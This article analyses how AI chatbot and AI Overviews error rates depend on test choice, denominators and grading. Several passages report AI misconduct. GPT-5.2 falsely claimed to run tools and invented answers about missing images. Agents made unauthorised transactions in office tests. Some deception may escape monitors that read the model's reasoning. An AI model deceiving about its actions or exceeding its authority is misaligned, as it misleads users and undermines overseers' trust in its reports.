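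Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. That agreement is less impressive if they approved most of the responses, because more of it could be due to chance. Two clinicians approving responses at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair. With this much disagreement, it is unwise to read 92% as the share of replies that a psychiatrist would endorse. Comparisons between models are less affected, because the same disagreements affect the scores of both models.

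OpenAI's selection of hard cases may have enlarged the jump from 27% to 92%. The company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Suppose two models each fail on 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 200 of those failures are the same. A test made from the first model's 500 failures would give that model 0% and the second 60%, even though they are equally good overall. The size of this effect in OpenAI's results is unknown. The 65% comes from a fresh sample of traffic, which avoids the effect, so it is probably a better guide to the improvement than the 89%.

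OpenAI's next update on the subject, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), was less informative. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others, but it doesn't give the rates before or after. If the first figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the old share was at most 67%, because the new share can't exceed 100%. The older system would then have failed at least a third of these tests.

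### Why developers test on hard cases

OpenAI's main argument for hard-case tests is that the relevant conversations are too rare for measurements of real use to be enough on their own. The arithmetic supports this. If a new model halves the failure rate on ordinary sensitive conversations, from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 4,700 graded conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one message in 10,000 is relevant, the tester would have to search about 47 million messages to find that many. On hard cases where the rate falls from 50% to 25%, about 55 conversations per model are enough.

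Hard cases can also reveal an improvement that a general test would miss or even count as a step backwards. The October update lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, the factual benchmark in the earlier examples, from 46% to 44%. Someone choosing between versions by that score would have kept the older one, which complied with OpenAI's mental-health standards in 27% of hard cases.

The gains didn't carry over to every later model. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), in which OpenAI describes its safety tests of GPT-5.2, reports scores on the mental-health cases of 68.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 91.5% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.1 had done worse in this area. Since perhaps one message in 10,000 comes from such a conversation, an overall rate could hardly have shown the problem.

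OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores from a set of tests called Production Benchmarks. According to OpenAI, the conversations in these tests represent challenging examples from real use, and the tests are difficult on purpose. The card states, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic," though the name of the tests could easily suggest that they are. It includes similar warnings beside the tests for users under 18 and the simulated mental-health conversations.

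OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks because its models had come close to perfect scores on the older standard tests. If a developer keeps replacing solved cases with unsolved ones, it can report much the same score year after year even as the product improves. OpenAI also changes its policies, datasets and graders over time, and advises against comparing scores across system cards.

A chatbot's score can depend more on the test cases than on the model. HealthBench is a test that grades health conversations against a list of criteria for each one. GPT-6 Astra scores 95.5 out of 100 on HealthBench Consensus, 64.7 on a version for clinicians' work, 58.3 on the main test and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. An older model, GPT-5.5, scores 95.6, 51.8, 56.5 and 31.5, in the same order. Each model's scores on the easiest and hardest versions differ by about 60 points, while the two models differ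 by at most about 13 points on any version.

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because a long answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria. On the main test, GPT-5.5 leads Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trails 56.5 to 58.3 after it.

### What a sample of ordinary use adds

For the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI measured deception both in real traffic and on hard cases. The card counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by claiming that the model ran a tool when it did not.

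| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had drawn deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Questions that need a search, with a broken search tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks chosen to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| The same, with strict rules on the form of the answer | 34.3% | 88.8% |

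The deception rate in real traffic fell by almost four-fifths. Over the same period, deception about missing images under strict rules, an unusual case, rose from about a third of cases to nearly nine in ten. Someone who saw only the real-traffic rate would have had no reason to suspect this increase.

OpenAI looked into the increases and concluded that they were less alarming than they appear. Some image prompts allowed only an integer as the answer, so the model could not say that the image was missing without breaking the instructions. On some of the coding tasks, the model tried to write the whole missing program, which OpenAI calls arguably benign. This is a fair explanation, but the consequences depend on the task. If a nurse asked for a single number from a chart that had failed to upload, an invented number could be dangerous whatever the reason for it.

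The 1.6% figure might also leave out deception that doesn't show up in the models' written reasoning. OpenAI ran the models on a large sample of traffic before release and used automated monitors to read that reasoning.

Dividing a hard-case error rate by a fixed number does not reliably give the ordinary rate. In the top two rows of the table, the hard-case rate was 1.5 times the ordinary rate for GPT-5.1 and 3.4 times for GPT-5.2.

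In the same document, OpenAI does use a fixed factor for its fairness test. The test uses over 600 prompts to measure harmful stereotypes in how a model treats users with typically male or female names. OpenAI chose prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed a lot of bias, and judged them to be about ten times harder than normal use. It therefore divides the result by ten, giving 0.0128 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.00997 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Dividing both results by ten does not affect the comparison between the models, but the deception results are a reason to doubt that either number is close to the bias in actual use.

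The case for query-weighted error rates is that they directly describe what users encounter, don't favour the newer model through the choice of cases, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's use of real ChatGPT queries to measure factual errors a great idea, though he was surprised not to see several levels of error checking.

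OpenAI later went further by replaying real work with GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. It simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and graded any misbehaviour by severity. Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The severity scale makes this more useful than a simple count. OpenAI describes the overall prevalence of misbehaviour as very low, but cautions that its staff's work differs from that of outside customers, so the result doesn't directly measure safety for those customers.

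A query-weighted error rate also depends on when the queries were collected. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting (*Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share on Election Day at over 5%. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 14% of election questions and 2% of all others. If the share of election questions rose from 0.51% to 5%, its overall error rate would rise from 2.06% to 2.6% with no change in the chatbot.

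Estimates for the rarest categories are uncertain even in a sample of 250,000 conversations. Anthropic found that requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, which is about five in a sample of that size.

### Wrong claims and wrong responses

Published rates of factual error in ordinary use depend most visibly on whether the developer counts claims or responses. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and used another model with web access to look for mistakes. It reported the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one major factual error. The news site Aigazine gives the results from OpenAI's charts as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The 0.8% figure is consistent with the system card's text, where OpenAI reports a rate below 1% in each of five subject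 areas when the model can browse the web.

OpenAI explains in the launch post for GPT-5.2 that error rates are far lower per claim than per response because most responses contain many claims. If errors were independent and each response contained about seven claims, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would produce a rate of about 5.8% per response. This calculation is rough because the published rate per claim includes minor errors and the rate per response doesn't.

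The severity of errors can matter as much as their number. An OpenAI chart gives three figures for each of the first GPT-5 models in production traffic.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

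In the first row, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, and about one in 22 was wrong. If those errors had been spread randomly, 29% of responses would have contained at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses. The improvement over the older o3 also depends on the unit of measurement. It is 65% by claims and 78% by responses.

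The GPT-5.2 card includes a second set of results for GPT-5 Thinking, which Aigazine gives as error rates of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. The claim rate is a quarter of the figure in the earlier chart, while the response rate is half again as high. OpenAI notes that its comparisons use the latest versions of older models, which could explain the changes, as could different prompts or a different grader. Comparing GPT-5's old claim rate of 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% gives an improvement of 82%, but OpenAI's own side-by-side test gives 27%.

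Later publications make the ordinary error rate harder to find. *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, by Peters, reports two improvements relative to the previous model. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. As with the sensitive conversations, these relative figures do not give the actual error rate.

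For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. It measured how often Astra's responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged error. OpenAI expects these rates to be much higher than in production and warns readers not to treat them as production rates, so they don't replace the GPT-5.2 figures. The test also depends on users noticing mistakes. Someone who believes a wrong drug dose has no reason to flag it, so the most convincing errors may be the least likely to enter the test.

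OpenAI reports some tests of how well a model resists deliberate attacks as an average over single attempts, and others as how often the model withstands all *n* attempts. The two kinds of figures are not directly comparable. If attempts were independent, a model that withstood 99% of them would withstand 15 in a row only 86% of the time.

### Two denominators for "hallucination rate"

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience. Like the firm's figure for GPT-5, this is a percentage of only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so it can't be used alone to work out the number of wrong answers. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a 59% rate would mean 59 wrong answers if the model failed to answer 100 questions correctly, and 295 if it failed to answer 500 correctly.

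| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong ÷ all questions | Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 118 | 82 | 11.8% | 59% |
| B | 300 | 413 | 287 | 41.3% | 59% |
| A, after learning 50 answers | 850 | 118 | 32 | 11.8% | 79% |

Model B gives three and a half times as many wrong answers as model A, but both have the same hallucination rate under the firm's formula. In the last row, model A correctly answers 50 questions that it used to decline. It gives no more wrong answers than before, yet its hallucination rate rises by 20 percentage points.

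The formula is still useful for measuring how a model responds when it lacks the correct answer. Dividing by all questions would obscure model A's habit of guessing, because it answers so many questions correctly. But someone who wants to know how often to expect a false answer needs the error rate across all questions, and calculating that requires the accuracy figure as well.

In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reported an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The benchmark may measure misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, such as promising a reminder it has no way to send, rather than the share of factual answers that are false. OpenAI listed the scores among its alignment results, and elsewhere in the post it describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims.

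OpenAI also writes that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misstate what it could do. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, so the row very probably reports that evaluation, although OpenAI doesn't say so. If so, the 4.2% doesn't measure how often Astra gets a date or a dose wrong. The 4.2% and the 59% come from different versions of the model and almost certainly measure different behaviour, so neither can confirm or refute the other.

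### Whether the test covered the product

A chatbot is a model plus instructions, search tools, filters and default settings, and a test may leave some of these out. OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks for Astra without the safeguards that ChatGPT adds, to check the model's underlying behaviour. The product could therefore perform better than the model did in the test.

A chatbot could also do worse in ordinary use than in its developer's tests. OpenAI ran its factual tests of GPT-5.2 with the maximum reasoning effort and a search tool, so they don't measure the quick answers a user gets without a search. In the launch post for Astra, OpenAI notes that the scores are the best achieved at any effort setting, and that tests in its research environment or through its developer interface may give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

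The Astra system card reports tests in which OpenAI had models do office work on a computer, with many opportunities for unintended harm. OpenAI tested each model alone, then with the instructions that users get by default, which tell the model when to stop and ask for approval. With the instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, and unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.0%. Testing the models only without the instructions would have more than doubled the apparent failure rate of the Sol product, but would have been nearly accurate for Astra.

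The same problem arises when outsiders do the testing. In autumn 2026, a US nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, examined what seven AI products told voters, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. The researchers judged 5.9% of answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, to be serious because they could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

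Claude did worst on questions about voting, with faults in about a third of its answers, compared with a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Across all election questions, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, or 10.9% if misleading claims count too.

Forum AI's tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok produced far higher numbers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure is higher mostly because it counts more kinds of failure. The gap between 36% and the other study's 5.1% is harder to explain because the two studies used different questions, products and graders.

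Gardner's researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they are things people look up rather than trick questions. But people may phrase questions differently for a chatbot, and the mix of questions in the test may not match the mix that chatbots receive. The 13.9% rate is closer to ordinary use than the result of a hard-case test would be, but it isn't weighted by how often people ask each question of any of the seven products.

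It also matters whether the researchers tested the products through the public apps or through the interfaces that software developers use. The announcement names the products but not the method of access, and it leaves the full methodology to a later report.

A Meta spokesman called the findings of an earlier test of election answers "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot, Fortune (2024) reported. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes similar replies from two companies, which said that testing through developer interfaces had missed their election safeguards. Anthropic said that its safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later.

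The objection is sound if the claim is about the chatbot, but "meaningless" is too strong, because other companies build products on the developer interface and voters use those products too. When asked about this, the Meta spokesman pointed to a guide on responsible use but wasn't sure whether it mentioned elections.

Anthropic also published results from a test of more than 600 election prompts, which it ran before the midterms. Two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, started a web search 92% and 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users are consistently routed to current information. But the test recorded only whether the model searched, and a model can search, find an old page and repeat last year's deadline. The same version of Claude could therefore search 92% of the time and still make errors in one answer in three.

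To find out how often the Claude app misinforms voters, someone would have to ask it voters' own questions under its normal settings and check the answers against each state's rules. Running the same questions through the developer interface in the same week would show how much the safeguards contribute.

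## Why Google's AI search answers have several error rates

Published failure rates for AI Overviews range from under 1 in 7 million to 61%. Google, a start-up and two university teams

 chose different searches and counted different things as failures. Outsiders can test AI Overviews more easily than most AI products, because anyone can type a question into Google and read the result.

### Rocks, glue and 1 in 7 million

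Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the US in May 2024. Within weeks, people were sharing overviews that advised eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Google replied in a blog post that the bad results were generally for uncommon queries. Almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and one of the few websites that addressed it had republished satire. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google added that many of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

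Google said in the post that the accuracy of AI Overviews was "on par" with that of featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page above the other results. Google gave no accuracy figure for either feature, so the comparison doesn't provide an error rate.

The other claim is that Google found a content-policy violation on fewer than 1 in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Google describes a violation as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its policies, so the figure doesn't cover ordinary factual errors, such as an overview that gives the wrong opening year for a museum.

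The error rate per unique query also differs from the error rate per search. Suppose people make 70 million searches using 7 million different queries, and one of those queries produces a violation. If people enter that query 100,000 times, 1 search in 700 shows the violation, but if they enter it only once, the rate is 1 in 70 million. Google's measure would be 1 in 7 million unique queries in both cases.

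Google says it monitors feedback and outside reports, but doesn't explain how it found the violations it counted. By the rule of three, a random sample would need about 21 million overviews with no violations to support a rate this low. Human reviewers could hardly have read that many in a few weeks, so the count almost certainly relied on software, user reports or both, and probably missed some violations.

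### The Oumi test

The best-known accuracy figure for AI Overviews, 91%, comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested them at the request of the New York Times. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, the factual benchmark in the earlier examples. Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote them, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

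*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi tested the overviews. Oumi's software ran each search, expanded the overview, took a screenshot and converted it to text. It also downloaded the passages the overview cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview's answer with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether those passages supported each claim.

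An overview counts as "correct" here if it answers the question correctly, even if it gets other details wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes one that gave the right age at death for the baseball pitcher Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. If the question was about his age, that overview would still count as correct.

Webb's breakdown covers 1,609 overviews by Gemini 3. Oumi analysed only those in which every citation pointed to a specific passage its software could find.

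| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and sources support every claim | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, but at least one claim lacks support | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The cited sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in these overviews. Webb calls only the overviews in the first row of the table "trustworthy", so the other 61% count as untrustworthy, though most of them give the right answer. An unsupported claim may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it by clicking the links. An overview can also cite a good source and still get the answer wrong. In one of the Times's examples, the overview linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

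Support for the answers seems to have worsened as accuracy improved. Oumi had usable overviews from both Gemini versions for only 158 queries. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94% of these, and correct answers with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The rise in unsupported claims is too large to attribute to chance, but the rise in accuracy might be chance in a sample this small.

The Decoder and Search Engine Land describe the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers. In Webb's chart, the percentages are shares of all 158 answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

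### Google's objections

Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that a Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes". Google objects that SimpleQA is full of errors, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for.

Errors in the benchmark's answers would make some correct overviews look wrong. Google prefers its own version of SimpleQA, which has fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the original questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3 percentage points. If AI Overviews scored 3 points higher on Google's version, the error rate would fall from 9% to 6%, and Google's objection would explain a third of the measured errors.

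Webb answers the objection to AI grading by saying that Oumi checked its graders by hand and that the whole industry, including Google, uses such graders. In a sample of 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi++ made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negatives. The sample is very small, so the upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is still 11%. The objection probably matters less for the 91% than for the 67%, because comparing a short answer with a known one is easier than deciding whether a passage supports a claim.

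The objection about the choice of questions is stronger. Ortiz explains that SimpleQA's question writers kept only questions that made at least one of two older OpenAI models hallucinate. Each question also needed a single indisputable answer that would not change. SimpleQA is therefore a test of hard cases, so the 9% error rate doesn't measure how often Google's answers to people's actual searches are wrong. Maarten Sap, who researches language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid". He also said that outside tests are crucial, and that testing through the ordinary search page is a good method and the only one available.

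For simple factual questions, the error rate on everyday searches is probably lower than 9%. But questions that were hard for the older models may not be as hard for AI Overviews, because an obscure fact that a model can't remember may be easy to find with a search engine. Many people also search for advice or explanations, and a test made only of questions with one short answer can't measure how well overviews handle those.

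The test also has no comparison group. As The Decoder points out, Oumi didn't measure how often people would have reached the right answer from the ordinary search results.

### Trending searches

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used people's real searches. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they took 55,393 trending queries from Google's public lists and ran them from a US location. Overviews appeared on 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. The share was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

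The researchers used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the pages that the overview cited. It classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. No cited page mentioned the fact in 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another in 1.4%. In 41.9% of overviews, every claim had support.

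Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. In the other two cases, the model's verdict was too lenient. Only 40 of the 100 verdicts were for claims the model had called supported, though such claims make up 89% of the total, so the check gives only a rough idea of how many unsupported claims the model missed.

Other problems make the 11.0% too high. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media and video pages, so a claim that relied on a YouTube video could look unsupported. More than half of the claims marked as contradicted or missing came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If all of these claims were supported, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the rate, because they often changed after Google wrote the overview but before the researchers captured the page.

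This study measured whether overviews matched their sources, not whether their claims were true. According to Google, the rock overview faithfully linked to a site that had republished satire, so this study would have counted its advice as supported. It would have counted a true statement as a failure if none of the cited pages mentioned it.

### Health answers

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of health advice in AI Overviews. According to Search Engine Journal, reporters tried a range of health searches and showed the overviews to charities and medical experts. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another overview listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of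 a cancer charity said was wrong. The mental health charity Mind called some of the advice on psychosis and eating disorders "very dangerous".

Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the overviews linked to reputable sources, and that the vast majority of AI Overviews are factual and helpful.

A real example proves that a failure can happen and lets an expert judge how serious it is, which isn't possible from a percentage. The pancreatic cancer answer is strong evidence on both points, and it would be just as serious if overviews were right 99.9% of the time. Individual answers can also matter in law. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

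Examples like these can't show how often failures happen, because the reporters were looking for bad answers and published the ones they found. Three dangerous overviews might come from 10 searches or from 1,000. The overviews that went viral in 2024 are even less informative about frequency. People shared them because they were bizarre, and had little reason to share ordinary correct answers.

An example also has to be genuine. In 2024, Google encouraged anyone who saw a suspicious screenshot to run the search themselves. Repeating the search can confirm a failure but can't rule one out, because the Guardian found that the same search could produce different overviews at different times. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), which compared results for 14,212 queries, found that AI-written results vary more than ordinary search results do between runs, between types of device, and with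 small changes in wording. A full capture of the page, with the date and the exact query, is much better evidence than a cropped screenshot.

Eight months after the Guardian's report, a team at Northwestern University measured how often such failures occur. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), the team sent Google 3,611 health questions from the HealthBench test between 16 and 18 September. Google showed overviews for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1, a language model, then graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for the test.

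The results differ sharply by criterion. For 861 questions, the physicians' criteria included a general requirement that the answer contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of overviews met it. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid. One such claim was that blood tests every two weeks are enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2% of overviews made at least one of the named claims. Among overviews that had met the general requirement, 28% made at least one.

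A grader probably finds more mistakes when it is told what to look for. The 22.2% rate covers only questions with a named mistake, not all health answers. The same failures come to about 13% of all 3,474 graded overviews. The overall error rate could be higher because physicians can't anticipate every mistake.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another. That comparison used only criteria that many questions share, so it is weaker evidence that the model can recognise the specific errors behind the 22.2%.

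The overviews did better on emergencies. On 413 questions that called for urgent care, 94.9% of overviews recommended it with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not.

The questions came from a test designed for chatbots, and half of them were over 30 words long, much longer than a typical search. When the researchers looked only at shorter questions, the overall score for accuracy and completeness barely changed, but the proportion of overviews that cited no sources fell from 9.4% to 5.8%.

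Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether cited pages supported the statements attached to them, using the public version of HallOumi. It judged only 47.1% supported. The researchers compared 100 of its verdicts with human judgements and found that it recognised 76.1% of supported statements and 90.9% of unsupported ones. They could then correct the result by rearranging the formula for an imperfect grader:

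corrected rate = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 56.7%

The correction is workable here because supported and unsupported statements are both common. But the 95% confidence interval is still wide, from 45% to 69%, mostly because 100 statements is a small sample.

If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates in Oumi's test, correcting for them would raise the share of supported claims from 67% to about 86%. HallOumi++ is a newer model and appears to make fewer mistakes, so this correction may not apply. Still, a possible change of 19 points is a good reason to check more than 25 overviews.

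Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how well it scored on the physicians' criteria. Overviews without any citations scored about the same as the rest. A low support rate makes answers harder to verify, but it doesn't imply an equally low accuracy rate.

### How all the rates can be right

| What counts as a failure | Out of | Failure rate | Source |
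|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | Unique queries with an overview, 2024 | Under 1 in 7 million | Google |
| Wrong answer to the question | 1,609 overviews, SimpleQA | 9% | Webb |
| Wrong answer, or any unsupported claim | The same 1,609 overviews | 61% | Webb |
| Unsupported claim | 4,876 claims, SimpleQA | 33% | Webb |
| Unsupported claim | 98,020 claims, trending queries | 11.0% | Xu and colleagues |
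| Claim that a cited page contradicts | The same 98,020 claims | 2.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| At least one unsupported claim | 7,491 overviews, trending queries | 58% | Xu and colleagues |
| Unsupported statement, after correction | 12,175 cited statements, health | 43% | Agnoli and colleagues |
| Error that physicians had named | 2,065 overviews, health | 22.2% | Agnoli and colleagues |

The rates for unsupported claims are 33%, 11.0% and 43%, and they differ partly because the studies used different rules for what counts as support. Xu and colleagues accepted evidence from anywhere in any page that the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from pages attached to that particular statement, and Oumi only from the passages that Google's links pointed to. Suppose an overview lists a drug's side effects and the evidence is three paragraphs below the linked passage. Only Oumi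 would count the claim as unsupported.

The Oumi and trending-query results are much closer when counted by whole overviews, at 61% and 58%, because the trending overviews contained about 13 claims each and Oumi's contained about three.

Even the rate for a single subject can depend heavily on the choice of questions. In the trending sample, 94.8% of health claims were supported, the highest share of any category. In the Northwestern test, the corrected figure for health was 56.7%. The first figure comes from just 74 overviews of health topics that were popular that spring, and the second from thousands of detailed questions written for a medical test. Different grading rules also contribute to the gap, and nobody has run both sets of questions through the same grader to separate the two effects.

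The 9% is the most relevant figure for someone deciding whether to believe a short factual answer, though they should allow for the difficulty of the questions. The support rates matter more to a reader who relies on the links to check answers, and the 22.2% matters most to a person with a complicated medical question.

### Errors per hour

The Times multiplied the Oumi result by Google's traffic of more than five trillion searches a year. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes its conclusion that Google provides "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Other outlets repeated the calculation, which deserves the same scrutiny as Google's own figures.

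Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The 51 million figure assumes every search shows an overview. If overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, as in the trending sample, it falls to about 7 million.

Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a figure of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, which is the result if half of all searches show an overview.

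| Share of searches with an overview | Errors per hour if 9% are wrong | If 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 7.0 million | 2.3 million |
| 50% | 25.7 million | 8.6 million |
| 100% | 51.4 million | 17.1 million |

The 100% row is wrong, since many searches don't produce an overview, but the true share is uncertain. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* says AI answers appear at the top of most US queries. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of 146 million results pages by the marketing firm Ahrefs, in which overviews appeared on 44.1% of medical queries. That was more than double the overall rate, so the overall rate was below about 22%.

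The 13.7% isn't conclusive either, because a different mix of queries could easily give a much higher or lower share. More than half of the trending queries were about sports, and many were only two words long. Overviews appeared on 3.4% of two-word queries and 58.1% of those with six words or more. A query also counts once each time it appears in the daily lists, whether a thousand people searched for it or a million. Removing repeated queries raises the share to 16.0%. The test covered only the US, while the five trillion searches are worldwide.

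The error rate is no more certain than the share of searches that show an overview, because the calculation applies the 9% from SimpleQA to searches for football scores and opening hours. Google could settle the count by publishing that share and the error rate in a random sample of those searches.

Every entry in the table is in the millions, so the Times was right that a small error rate across Google's traffic produces a large number of errors. But the hourly total counts every error equally. Another of the Times's examples, an overview that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986, adds as much to the total as the advice about pancreatic cancer.

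Search volume also explains how alarming examples can keep appearing even if they are extremely rare. If AI overviews appeared on 13.7% of five trillion searches a year, Google would show 685 billion of them. If 1 in every 7 million gave a dangerous answer, that would be nearly 98,000 dangerous answers a year. This isn't an estimate of actual policy violations, because Google's 1-in-7-million figure counts unique queries and dates from 2024.

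### Google's own evaluation

Google evaluates AI Overviews internally. In an interview quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences*, Google's Robby Stein said the company has "deep evaluation metrics" and runs many types of questions. He also said the vast majority of people get high-quality responses, and Google told the Guardian something similar. But Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

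David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google had disputed the Oumi study without publishing comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data of its own. He argued that companies operating at this scale should fund independent audits.

In November 2026 Google published documentation for website owners, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. It covers how Google chooses which pages to link to, how it checks responses and links for accuracy, and what to do about a mistaken attribution. Its topics include checks before a response appears and ongoing evaluation, according to *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026).

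Schwartz also quotes the description of how an overview is made. Google's systems first confirm that the ranked search results are relevant, then give the model snippets from them. The model may run related searches to cover other parts of the question. It then writes a response based on the results and cites pages that support it. The Northwestern test suggests that the citations often failed on health questions in September, when the cited pages supported only a little over half of the statements attached to them.

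A user who knows that checks exist still doesn't know how many errors get past them. The system also keeps changing. Schwartz mentions that Google announced an update of Search to Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026, after all the tests described here. The new model may have raised or lowered any of these rates, and in Oumi's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, accuracy and support moved in opposite directions.

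## Experiments that measure how serious and how repeatable errors are

Most of the error rates so far count all errors equally. Some researchers have graded each error by severity to see whether systems with the same error rate can differ in how serious their errors are. Others have repeated the same tasks many times to see whether a system always fails on the same ones.

### Severity at equal error rates

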